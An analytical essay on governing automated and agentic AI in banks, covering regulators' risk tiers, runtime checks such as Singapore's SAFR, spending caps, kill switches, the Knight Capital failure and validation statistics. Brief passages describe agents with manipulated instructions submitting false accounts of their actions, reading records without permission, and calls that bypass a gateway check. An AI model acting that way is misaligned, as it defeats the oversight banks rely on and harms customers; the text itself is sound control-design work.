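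Steptoe lists seven factors in the OCC's tiering method: the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance. Explainability means that the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for legal duties such as the adverse action notice. Provenance is where the system came from, particularly whether the bank built it or relies on a vendor. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds the breadth of the system's permissions and its links to other systems, both of which the OCC mentions elsewhere as relevant to classification.

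These factors place each system in one of four tiers. Tier 1, "Critical", is for partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in this tier. Tier 2, "High", includes assisted underwriting, in which software helps a person assess the loan, and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Tier 4 is for software that is under full human control and exposes no customer or financial data.

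No formula combines the factors, and no tier carries a fixed set of controls. That suits a regulator whose banks range from one branch to thousands. It also means two careful examiners could put the same system in different tiers, and a bank that disagrees with its examiner has no calculation to cite.

The framework's scope is also odd. The OCC describes it as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI because the agency's model-risk guidance of April 2026 already covers other models. But most software that makes real-time credit decisions today is a scorecard or a conventional machine-learning model, so the best-known Tier 1 example describes systems that largely belong under that guidance. A bank would do better to rank all its systems on one list, because a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when an older model makes it.

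### The Bank of Thailand's rule by function

According to Kang's *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight whenever AI performs a "strategic function", which includes approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. "Requires" may be too strong, because the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) describes the guidelines, released on 12 September 2025, as voluntary. The guidelines also encourage firms to tell customers when AI is involved and to let them opt out.

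A rule of this kind is quick to apply and hard to evade. Whether a system approves loans is a matter of fact, so a project team can't avoid the rule by giving its system a low score for autonomy. Customers and journalists can also understand it. A ranking by consequence is easier to manipulate, because the team that wants to launch the system usually supplies the facts, and a lower tier may save that team months of work.

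But a list of functions can include minor decisions and miss serious ones. Approving a $100 overdraft is a credit approval, just as approving a mortgage is. The Thai list does not cover an agent that changes the phone number on a customer's account, yet a thief who gets the number changed can receive the bank's security codes and empty the account. Ranking by consequence covers this case, and Steptoe names changes to customer accounts among the uses that deserve priority. The Thai wording is also loose. "Participation or oversight" appears to allow a human on the loop, so a bank could comply by having one person watch a dashboard while software approves thousands of loans.

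The two approaches combine well. Kang, of the technology company DoiT International, proposes a way to classify code that AI agents write for banks. A change that affects a strategic function automatically gets the strictest oversight. Other changes are classified by closeness to the customer, reversibility and data sensitivity, and doubtful cases go to the strictest level. Kang has assessed the scheme only on paper, not in a working bank, but its order is sensible for decisions as well as for code. The function sets a minimum level of oversight, and the consequences can raise it. MAS similarly asks for controls in proportion to risk but singles out credit decisions and insurance underwriting for stricter scrutiny.

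### Three systems side by side

The table ranks an in-house machine-learning model that approves credit cards, an agent that releases fraud holds, and an agent that drafts business-loan memos. Both agents run on a vendor's language model. The fraud agent's tier is inferred from the OCC's description of Tier 1, and it fits with Greenberg Traurig's mention of such systems as a higher-consequence use.

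| | Card-approval model | Agent that releases fraud holds | Agent that drafts loan memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a mistake | A bad debt or a wrongful refusal | Money reaches a thief, or an honest payment stays blocked | An officer relies on a wrong figure |
| Reversibility | Partial | Very low once the money leaves | High until the officer signs |
| Impact | Moderate per case, many cases | High per case, many cases | High per case, few cases |
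| Autonomy | Decides alone between set scores | Decides alone | Drafts only |
| Data sensitivity | High | High | High |
| Explainability | Must support adverse action notices | Needs a record of the evidence behind each release | Officer can compare figures with the accounts |
| Provenance | In-house | Vendor | Vendor |
| OCC tier | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thai policy | Applies to credit approval | Probably applies, as approval of a transfer | Officer's approval satisfies it |
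| Authority to grant | Act autonomously, with referrals | Act autonomously on small payments to familiar payees, recommend on the rest | Assist |

Of the two Tier 1 systems, the fraud agent warrants more concern than the card model. The bank can lower the credit limit on a card it should not have issued, and it can invite a wrongly refused applicant to reapply if it discovers the mistake, but a released payment is usually gone within minutes. Most card applicants also just want a card, whereas some of the people dealing with the fraud agent work full-time on ways to fool it. If the bank can spare only one good team for controls, that team should work on the fraud agent, even though the card model decides more cases and probably has a longer file.

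The memo agent belongs in a lower tier only while the officer actually reads the accounts. If it gets access to the system that sends offers, it moves to Tier 1 immediately.

In time the fraud agent's owner will ask for a higher limit. Kang's scheme offers a useful way to handle such requests. It tightens oversight immediately after an anomaly or a widening of scope, but loosens it only after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval by compliance staff. For payments, at least, 20 is too few. An agent that fails 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the bank needs about 3,000 consecutive clean cases. This agent would handle that many in two days, but that is too short a time to encounter a new kind of fraud,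 and the bank can't call a release clean until victims have had time to complain.

### Boards, owners and checkers

Singapore has given banks deadlines for deciding who is responsible for their AI systems. MAS issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they cover old credit models as well as new agents. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the life of a system and the capability to run them.

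A bank in Singapore therefore has to know which systems it runs, and who is accountable for them, a year before it has to meet the detailed expectations on testing and monitoring. That is the right order, though a bank could have a good inventory and still run dangerous systems during that year. The larger gap is in guidance on agents, the systems that worry people most. MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, so banks will be building their inventories before they know what it expects. A March 2026 handbook, written by a group that included 24 banks, insurers and capital-market firms, offers some practical help. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, it covers finding AI in use, judging its materiality and building the inventory.

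MAS makes the board and senior management responsible for setting the bank's appetite for AI risk and reviewing its policies, and lets them use existing committees if those work. A board can't examine each system, but it can decide which decisions software may never make alone and how much the bank is prepared to lose before someone stops a system. To do this, it needs reports that cover more than average accuracy. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that internal reports include exceptions to controls, incidents, payments or corrections owed to customers, and concentrations, such as several important systems depending on one vendor.

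The owner of an automated decision should come from the business that profits from it, because whoever gains from the approvals should also answer for the defaults and wrongful refusals. For the card model, that is the head of card lending. Banks may prefer to name the head of data science, who can explain how the model works but doesn't set the credit policy or have a revenue target that is easier to meet when the model approves more people.

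Risk and compliance staff should challenge the rank and be able to raise it. They should not own the system, and if they design its controls, someone else should approve those controls, as the maker-checker principle requires.

Internal audit can test whether the list is complete by taking 50 refused applications and 50 frozen accounts and tracing each back to the decision that caused it. If that decision isn't on the list, the auditor has found a gap that the owner's annual confirmation would have missed. The auditor can also compare each agent's live access rights with its written authority, which takes little effort.

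### Vendors

A financial institution remains responsible for the decisions of a system it buys from a vendor. MAS holds institutions accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide. The OCC takes the same view of outsourcing, and Greenberg Traurig extends it to cases where a bank's software supplier has built its product on another company's model. The bank may have no contract with that company and may not know it is involved.

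A contract can still help considerably. According to National Law Review, the points the OCC raises include who bears the cost of model errors and the resulting harm to customers, whether the vendor must give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank may test, restrict or end its use of the system. Advance notice is probably the most useful in practice. A month's warning of a new model gives the bank time to try it on old cases, whereas compensation comes after customers have been harmed, and vendors usually cap it.

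A small bank may get none of these terms from a large AI company, but it can still control how much authority it gives the product. MAS advises firms to consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third-party service whose risks they cannot reduce to a level they accept. If the vendor won't give notice of model changes, the bank can let the product draft memos but not issue loans. The bank should therefore consider the vendor's terms as part of the ranking, before it decides what the system may do.

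### "Reasonable steps" in the United Kingdom

UK law assigns responsibility to named people. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop the breach. No senior manager role exists specifically for AI, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects larger banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole.

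In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The FCA had said that its existing rules, including this regime, were adequate for AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

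The committee had identified a real difficulty. A head of lending in 1990 could take reasonable steps by choosing good officers, reading some of their files and asking about any that looked unusual. A head of lending whose model decides 20,000 applications a day sees none of them. It would be absurd to blame that person for every wrong refusal, and nearly as absurd to blame them for none because the model was too complicated to follow.

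A case that did not involve AI suggests how far a manager's responsibility for an automated system might extend. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier properly. Abarca was at fault for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier was ready, though nobody expected him to have read the code.

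For an automated lending system, the equivalent steps would mostly come before any individual decision. The manager should know which decisions the system makes and why it has its rank, have seen test results from someone who did not build it, and have set the figures that would trigger a suspension. Once the system is running, the manager should check those figures and act on them. It is also worth spending an hour a month reading ten refusals picked at random. A manager who has never read a refusal will have trouble explaining to a regulator or an applicant what the system does, though such a small sample is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one case in a thousand.

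On this view, a manager whose well-tested model fails in a way no one could have foreseen has probably done enough, but one who received six weekly reports of rising complaints from self-employed applicants and left the model running has not. Nor has a manager who is the named owner of 200 systems, since nobody can take those steps for that many. Banks should limit how many high-ranking systems each manager owns, much as they limit how many staff report to one person.

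Personal liability could also backfire if managers who fear it hire reviewers only to have a review on record. Regulators can discourage this by asking what the reviewers changed.

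## Limits checked before an action takes effect

A senior manager can set limits at which a bank should suspend a system, but the system may exceed them long before anyone reads a report. Suppose a British bank lets an agent raise customers' credit card limits by up to £2,000 each. One night a fault makes the agent grant the maximum to 50 customers a second, adding £100,000 of available credit each second. Within an hour, 180,000 customers can borrow an extra £360 million between them. If the bank's software refuses any increase that would take the day's total above £5 million, the increases stop after 50 seconds, when 2,500 customers have received them.

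Available credit becomes a loss only when customers borrow it and fail to repay. If they borrowed half of it and failed to repay 4% of what they borrowed, the bank would lose £7.2 million without the cap and £100,000 with it. The bank could withdraw unused credit the next morning, but not what customers had already spent. No single increase exceeded £2,000, so a control that checked each increase separately would have allowed all 180,000 increases.

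### Rewriting an approver's authority

Most of what a bank relied on when a person approved these increases has a software counterpart.

| With an approver | With the card-limit agent |
|---|---|
| A letter stating the approver's limit | A mandate: up to £2,000 per customer in 12 months, £5 million a day in total |
| Logins suited to the job | Rights to read account histories and request an increase, and nothing more |
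| A colleague who releases the transaction | A separate program that changes the limit |
| Signing, refusing, or asking a senior officer | A run-time check that allows, refuses or refers each request |
| A memo in the file | An automatic record of each request and its outcome |
| Suspension of the approver | A kill switch |
| A colleague who covers the work | A fallback mode in which staff handle urgent requests only |

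The agent's mandate has to spell out more than a human approver's letter does. An approver would take "£2,000 per customer" to mean a total, but software that tests each request separately would let the agent raise the same customer's limit five times in a week. An approver would also know not to raise the limit of someone who phoned yesterday about losing a job, but the mandate has to name the data that would reveal this to the agent. The mandate should also forbid anything it does not mention. Otherwise the agent might issue a second card, which gives the customer more credit without raising any limit.

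Tan reports that Ravi Menon, the former MAS chief, compares such a mandate to a power of attorney because an agent acts under the credentials of whoever gave it access. The comparison fits because a power of attorney lists what the holder may do, and a bank can refuse anything not on the list.

An AI agent acting for a customer needs permission from both the customer and the bank. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans trials in which agents move money for company treasurers. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, the company will set the agent's mandate, while each bank will set its own controls and its terms for accepting each instruction. A bank could therefore refuse a transfer that the company has authorised.

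### The Singapore proposal

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a design for checking agents' actions. Its eight industry co-authors include HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations, and does not anticipate either. By contrast, the AI guidelines that MAS (2025) proposed in November 2025 and issued in October 2026 do set expectations. A bank in Singapore can ignore SAFR, but it still has to show that it controls its agents in some other way.

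SAFR addresses a gap in timing. Model risk staff check a system before launch and auditors check it afterwards, but nobody checks at the moment it acts. Under SAFR, an agent that wants to do something first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of the intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that handle the envelope. For the card-limit agent, they would work like this:

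1. *Agent identity* compares the agent with a registry, and does so before any other test. An unregistered copy gets no further.
2. The *controls repository* supplies the rules that apply, here the £2,000 and £5 million limits along with any legal requirements and product rules.
3. The *disposition engine* tests the request against those rules and picks an outcome.
4. The *audit log* records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

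Firms have tried the design in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and the preparation of material for clients, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Fintech News Singapore names the firms behind the examples as Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. These trials are evidence that firms can build the checks, but weaker evidence that the checks prevent losses. Better evidence would include how many bad actions the checks stopped and how many they missed. SAFR mentions approving credit as something agents may do, but none of the three kinds of work is consumer lending, so applying the design to card limits is an extrapolation.

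The co-authors also have a commercial interest in making agents acceptable. *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the three companies are working on common ways to identify agents that shop for customers. That interest is no reason to reject the design, which banks can test using a free working version released by MAS, as Tan reported in October in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026).

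### Access rights and separate execution

A run-time check is useless if the agent can bypass it. If the card-limit agent holds a login for the system that stores card limits, a fault or tampered instructions could lead it to change them directly. The bank should therefore let the agent read account histories and submit requests, and give the login to a separate program, the executor, which acts only on requests that have passed the check. This is maker-checker in software, without the risk that a human checker is tired or wants to please the maker.

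Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, gave similar advice in November, warning consumers that safeguards are still too weak for them to give AI agents their banking passwords (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). An agent with the password can do anything the customer can, including empty the account, even if the customer only wanted help with the electricity bill. The bank also cannot tell whether the agent is following its instructions. MAS is developing a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank see whom an agent represents and what it may do.

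A framework for agents from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the technology and media industries, also recommends limiting, before an agent starts work, how much it can affect. A tighter limit might give the card-limit agent access only to customers who have asked for an increase. A fault at night could then affect a few hundred people at most, whatever the daily cap.

SAFR allows the checks to be installed in two ways. The agent can produce the envelope itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway is easier to add to a vendor's product and does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it cannot catch calls that take another route. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, is stricter. It requires a boundary that no action can bypass, and if the check itself fails, the system denies or postpones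 the action. That rule is clearly right for card limits, since a customer can wait a day for more credit, but it is harder to apply to payments.

### Allow, refuse or refer

Let x be the increase the agent requests, c the total increase the customer has had in the past 12 months, and T the total the bank has granted to all customers today. The check allows the request only if

c + x ≤ £2,000 and T + x ≤ £5 million

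A bank can get the counting wrong even though the arithmetic is simple. If ten copies of the agent each keep their own T, the real cap is £50 million. If T updates only every ten seconds, the fault can overshoot the cap by up to £1 million. The check also has to add x to T before the executor acts, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both use the last £2,000.

The bank also has to choose the cap. If it normally grants 2,000 increases a day averaging £1,000 each, a cap of £5 million leaves ample room. A cap of £50 million would let the fault run for more than eight minutes, even though it would look prudent in a policy document. During a sales campaign the head of card lending will probably ask for a higher cap, and someone who doesn't share the sales target should decide whether to grant it.

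SAFR has four outcomes. Deny, escalate and auto-execute correspond to refuse, refer and allow. The fourth, observe, lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring, which may help a bank learn how a new agent behaves. Monitoring doesn't protect anyone from an action the bank can't undo, so for a large payment, observe amounts to approval. Boksic lists five considerations for choosing among the outcomes: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could hurt a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. Checking for unusual actions would help with the card-limit fault, since 50 requests in a second is unusual for an agent that normally handles 2,000 a day.

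Some of these tests have definite answers, while others, such as whether the evidence is good enough, depend on probabilities. *Faramesh* requires that the same action under the same rules and circumstances always get the same answer, which makes a check much easier to test and to defend to an auditor. A sensible compromise is to let probabilistic tests refer or refuse a request, but never approve one that breaks a fixed limit. Even then, a test that wrongly refers 2% of 2,000 good requests a day gives staff 40 extra cases to review.

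SAFR criticises the usual practice of referring cases by "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record. A referral needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. A request for a credit increase, for example, can lapse. The check should not refer every request it blocks. If it sent each request above the daily cap to a person, the fault would put 177,500 cases in the queue within an hour. Once the cap is reached, the check should refuse further increases and wake one person.

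The record should include the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. The timings are useful because they would show, for example, if a reviewer approved an increase in four seconds. JPMorganChase also wants complete, tamper-evident records from the moment of execution, to help investigators.

SAFR acknowledges that the envelope is vulnerable to someone manipulating the agent's instructions so that it submits a false but consistent account of what it did. Boksic recommends comparing the agent's account with an independent record of its traffic. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound. If the agent reports that a customer earns £60,000, the check should look up the customer's income independently before deciding that £60,000 is enough.

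### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had an accident much like the card-limit fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

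In late July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on the old code, so when orders carrying the marker arrived on 1 August, that server ran the old code. The old code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. It made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

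Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares accumulated, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If these built up at an even pace, the account passed its limit in about a second.

Knight's monitoring relied on people. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they had to know the limits already because the screen didn't show them, and heavy trading made the screen's figures late and inaccurate. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but these weren't set up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, so technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from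 the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then developed the same fault. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit and loss limits.

The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires brokers to have controls that are reasonably designed to block orders beyond pre-set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule after a review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had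 not considered what would happen if the order router failed. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

A lender or payment firm can copy most of the rule's design. The check should run at the last point before an action leaves the firm, because Knight's earlier checks could not stop an error that arose after them. The cap should cover the whole firm and stop actions automatically. A test for duplicates would catch an agent that pays the same invoice 30 times. An annual certificate could also be useful if the executive who signs it has to state that the caps work. Knight's chief executive mistakenly certified only that procedures existed.

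However, a cap on money going out can't detect harm from refusals. If the card-limit agent wrongly refuses everybody, T stays at zero and the check passes every decision. A bank needs separate limits on harmful actions that cost it nothing, such as a maximum number of account freezes an hour. Bad loans also take months to become apparent, whereas Knight could see its unwanted shares the same morning and sell them, even if at a terrible price. A bank that has paid a thief may have nothing it can sell to recover the money. Customers of a broker that disconnects can often trade through another broker, but someone whose only bank card stops working may not be able to buy food.

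### Stopping a system and carrying on without it

US bank examiners have begun asking whether banks can shut AI systems down, who has the authority to intervene, and what limits apply to the systems' behaviour and access to data, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters story in The Standard based on three people familiar with the matter. Examiners also asked whether vendors met the bank's own standards, and one source said they wanted to know how a bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. Quartz (2026) adds that banks have to name the people or roles who may intervene and show written backup plans. Examiners have no special rules for these checks, and The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) notes that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve has pointed to existing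 risk frameworks.

These are good questions, but a bank can answer most of them with a document. An examiner would learn more by asking when the bank last used the switch, who used it and how many minutes it took. The person on duty at 3 a.m. needs the authority to stop the system without first reaching an executive. They should also be able to stop it before anyone knows what is wrong, since Knight's technicians made things worse by trying to repair a system that was still trading.

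The switch should act on the executor. If the bank switches off only the card-limit agent, the executor may still carry out thousands of requests that have already passed the check. Withdrawing the executor's permission to change limits stops every limit change, including those requested by a vendor's agent that the bank cannot switch off itself.

Stopping an AI system completely is not always the safest choice. An interviewee in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* warned that taking AI offline during payments or fraud screening, without a replacement, is itself an incident. The headline's 72% covers failure reporting as well as kill switches. The interviewee recommended first slowing the system, then restricting what it may do, then requiring people to approve its actions, and stopping it completely only as a last resort. For example, the card-limit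 agent could be limited to increases of £200. Having people approve every increase would be harder, since 2,000 requests a day at 12 minutes each would occupy 50 full-time staff.

When a fault affects another £100,000 every second, the bank has no time to work through the steps in order, so it should stop the agent first and then restore its authority gradually.

Banks need a better fallback for payments than waiting for a failed system to recover. Suppose a bank's fraud-screening system fails during an hour in which customers make 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Letting everything through could allow all 100 frauds, while blocking everything would stop 99,900 honest payments, including some wages and rent. The bank could instead use a simpler set of rules that allows small payments to people the customer has paid before and holds the rest. Card networks do something similar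 when a bank's systems are down, approving some purchases on its behalf within limits the bank set beforehand. The bank should run its fallback rules on real payments from time to time, because fraudsters' methods change and rules written two years ago may miss most current fraud. The fallback also shouldn't depend on the same vendor as the main system, since that vendor's failure could disable both.

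### Faults that stay within the limits

A slower version of the card-limit fault would never reach the cap. Suppose the agent misreads income data and, each day, raises the limits of another 1,000 customers by £2,000 each, which they can't afford. The daily total is £2 million, which is what the bank expects on an ordinary day. After two months, the agent has offered £120 million to the wrong people, and every increase has passed the check. Lowering the cap would not help much because it would also block increases for good customers. The bank can find this fault only by reviewing whether the decisions were right.

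Firms also tend to write rules in response to their last accident. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not examine whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems. A bank that adds a rule after each incident may end up with hundreds of rules and still have none that prevents the next incident. It can do better by listing the worst things the executor is technically able to do, such as raising every customer's limit at once, and checking that some rule prevents each of them, whatever the cause.

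Even a good rule may come too late for actions that the bank cannot undo. Menon would never give an agent standing access to anything where it could do irreversible damage. Taken literally, that would rule out most automated payments, since the bank often can't recover the money. But a bank can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds a customer's first large payment to a new payee for two hours, it can still cancel the payment before the money leaves. An analyst's phone call used to provide this delay. The delay could also make an honest customer lose the purchase of a house, so the bank needs a person who can release the payment sooner.

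## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

The agent that misread customers' incomes and raised the wrong people's credit limits stayed below its daily cap, so no run-time check would have stopped it. Its bank could have found the fault before launch by testing the agent on a few hundred old cases in which staff had already verified the income. It could also have found the fault a few months after launch by checking whether customers with new limits were falling behind on payments. US banks ran both kinds of checks on statistical models long before they had agents, and most of the method is worth keeping.

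### Validating a scorecard

A validator reviewing a bank's scorecard for personal loans starts with its *conceptual soundness*, or whether its design and data suit its purpose. If the developers used only data on customers who applied in branches, the scorecard may misjudge people who apply online.

*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. If the scorecard predicts that 4% of borrowers in a score band will default and 7% do, the bank is charging them too little, even if the scorecard ranks borrowers correctly. The comparison is most informative when the borrowers come from a later period than those the developers used to build the scorecard. *Ongoing monitoring* repeats such checks after launch, because the bank's products, its customers or the economy may change.

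All of this depends on *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation. Standing is probably the easiest of these to neglect, but without it, the head of lending can overrule a validator who finds a serious fault a week before launch.

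### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

Banks learned this vocabulary from guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The OCC's summary (2011) already divided validation into conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, and listed effective challenge as a central principle. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. It was never a regulation, but some banks evidently read it as one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an earlier bulletin in which the agency told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

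On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

The new text defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. A scorecard whose points came from logistic regression is therefore a model, although adding up the points is simple arithmetic. A table of points that two experienced lenders drew up from memory probably isn't, but it probably was under the older definition. As the FDIC set it out, that definition covered methods whose inputs came entirely from expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. Most run-time checks also fall outside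 the new definition, so a bank that wants an independent test of its daily cap has to arrange one on its own initiative.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that skips validation may therefore face no criticism if it loses nothing, but could face supervisory action after a year of bad lending.

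Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves the controls to each bank's own risk management. As a result, the guidance covers only part of some systems. If an agent collects an applicant's documents, calculates the applicant's income and passes it to a conventional credit model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. The OCC's November framework for examiners fills part of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that some model-risk principles may be instructive for such systems, with the frequency and independence of model-risk work adapted to how fast the systems change.

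In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's list of bulletins (2026), which runs to 13 November, does not include one, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since. The FDIC has asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, but that is a separate request. For now, a US bank that wants to validate an agent has to design most of the tests itself.

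### Where an agent needs different tests

Suppose the lender that receives 20,000 applications a day wants to replace its scorecard with an agent. The agent would gather the documents, establish the applicant's income and decide whether to approve the application.

A scorecard gives the same application the same score every time, but an agent may not. Suppose an agent reads a confusing payslip correctly four times out of five. Testing that payslip once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while testing it ten times reduces the chance to about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The tester should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the documents or whether a company's name ends in "Ltd" or "Limited". National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to allow for invented facts, hostile inputs and different behaviour on similar prompts.

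Errors also build up over several steps. If the agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To get the whole task wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, it would have to get each step wrong less than about once in 20,000. This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing catches a mistake. Real agents may do better, because a later document can reveal that an income figure is wrong, or worse, if they interpret every later document to fit the first mistake. Testing the steps separately won't show which happens, so the lender has to test whole applications too.

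Testers should examine what an agent opened and changed while reaching a decision, as well as the decision itself. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that a bank may treat activity outside an approved purpose as a control failure even when the result "appears reasonable". For example, an agent might correctly approve a loan after opening the account records of the applicant's husband, which it had no permission to read. A test that compares only final decisions would not detect the unauthorized access.

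Vendors cause a further problem when they change the underlying model. SR 26-2 advises banks to understand and monitor a vendor's product even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. That is feasible for a bought scorecard, which stays the same until the next version. But according to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that one validation may not be enough for an agent whose behaviour changes with updates and prompts.

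An inexpensive precaution is to test the agent every night on the same 500 applications, which have known correct results and which the vendor has never seen. If the agent normally gets between 488 and 495 right and one night gets 470, something has changed, whether or not the vendor announced it. This set is too small to detect a rise in serious errors from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, so an announced change still calls for the full test.

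Regulators seem unlikely to require any of this. In September, US federal banking agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers that would defer more to each bank's own risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The lender tests its agent on 3,000 representative applications, and reviewers find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

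(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%. At 20,000 decisions a day, that is 20 serious errors a day, or 7,300 a year. The true rate could be much lower, but this test cannot show that. If the reviewers had found one error, the upper limit would have been about 0.16%, or 32 errors a day.

The lender would need 60,000 trials without an error to get the limit down to one error a day. The agent could run them in a weekend, but people would need 12,000 hours to check the results at 12 minutes each. The time needed for checking restricts what a bank can prove about rare errors, so the caps and kill switches have to stay in place after a successful test.

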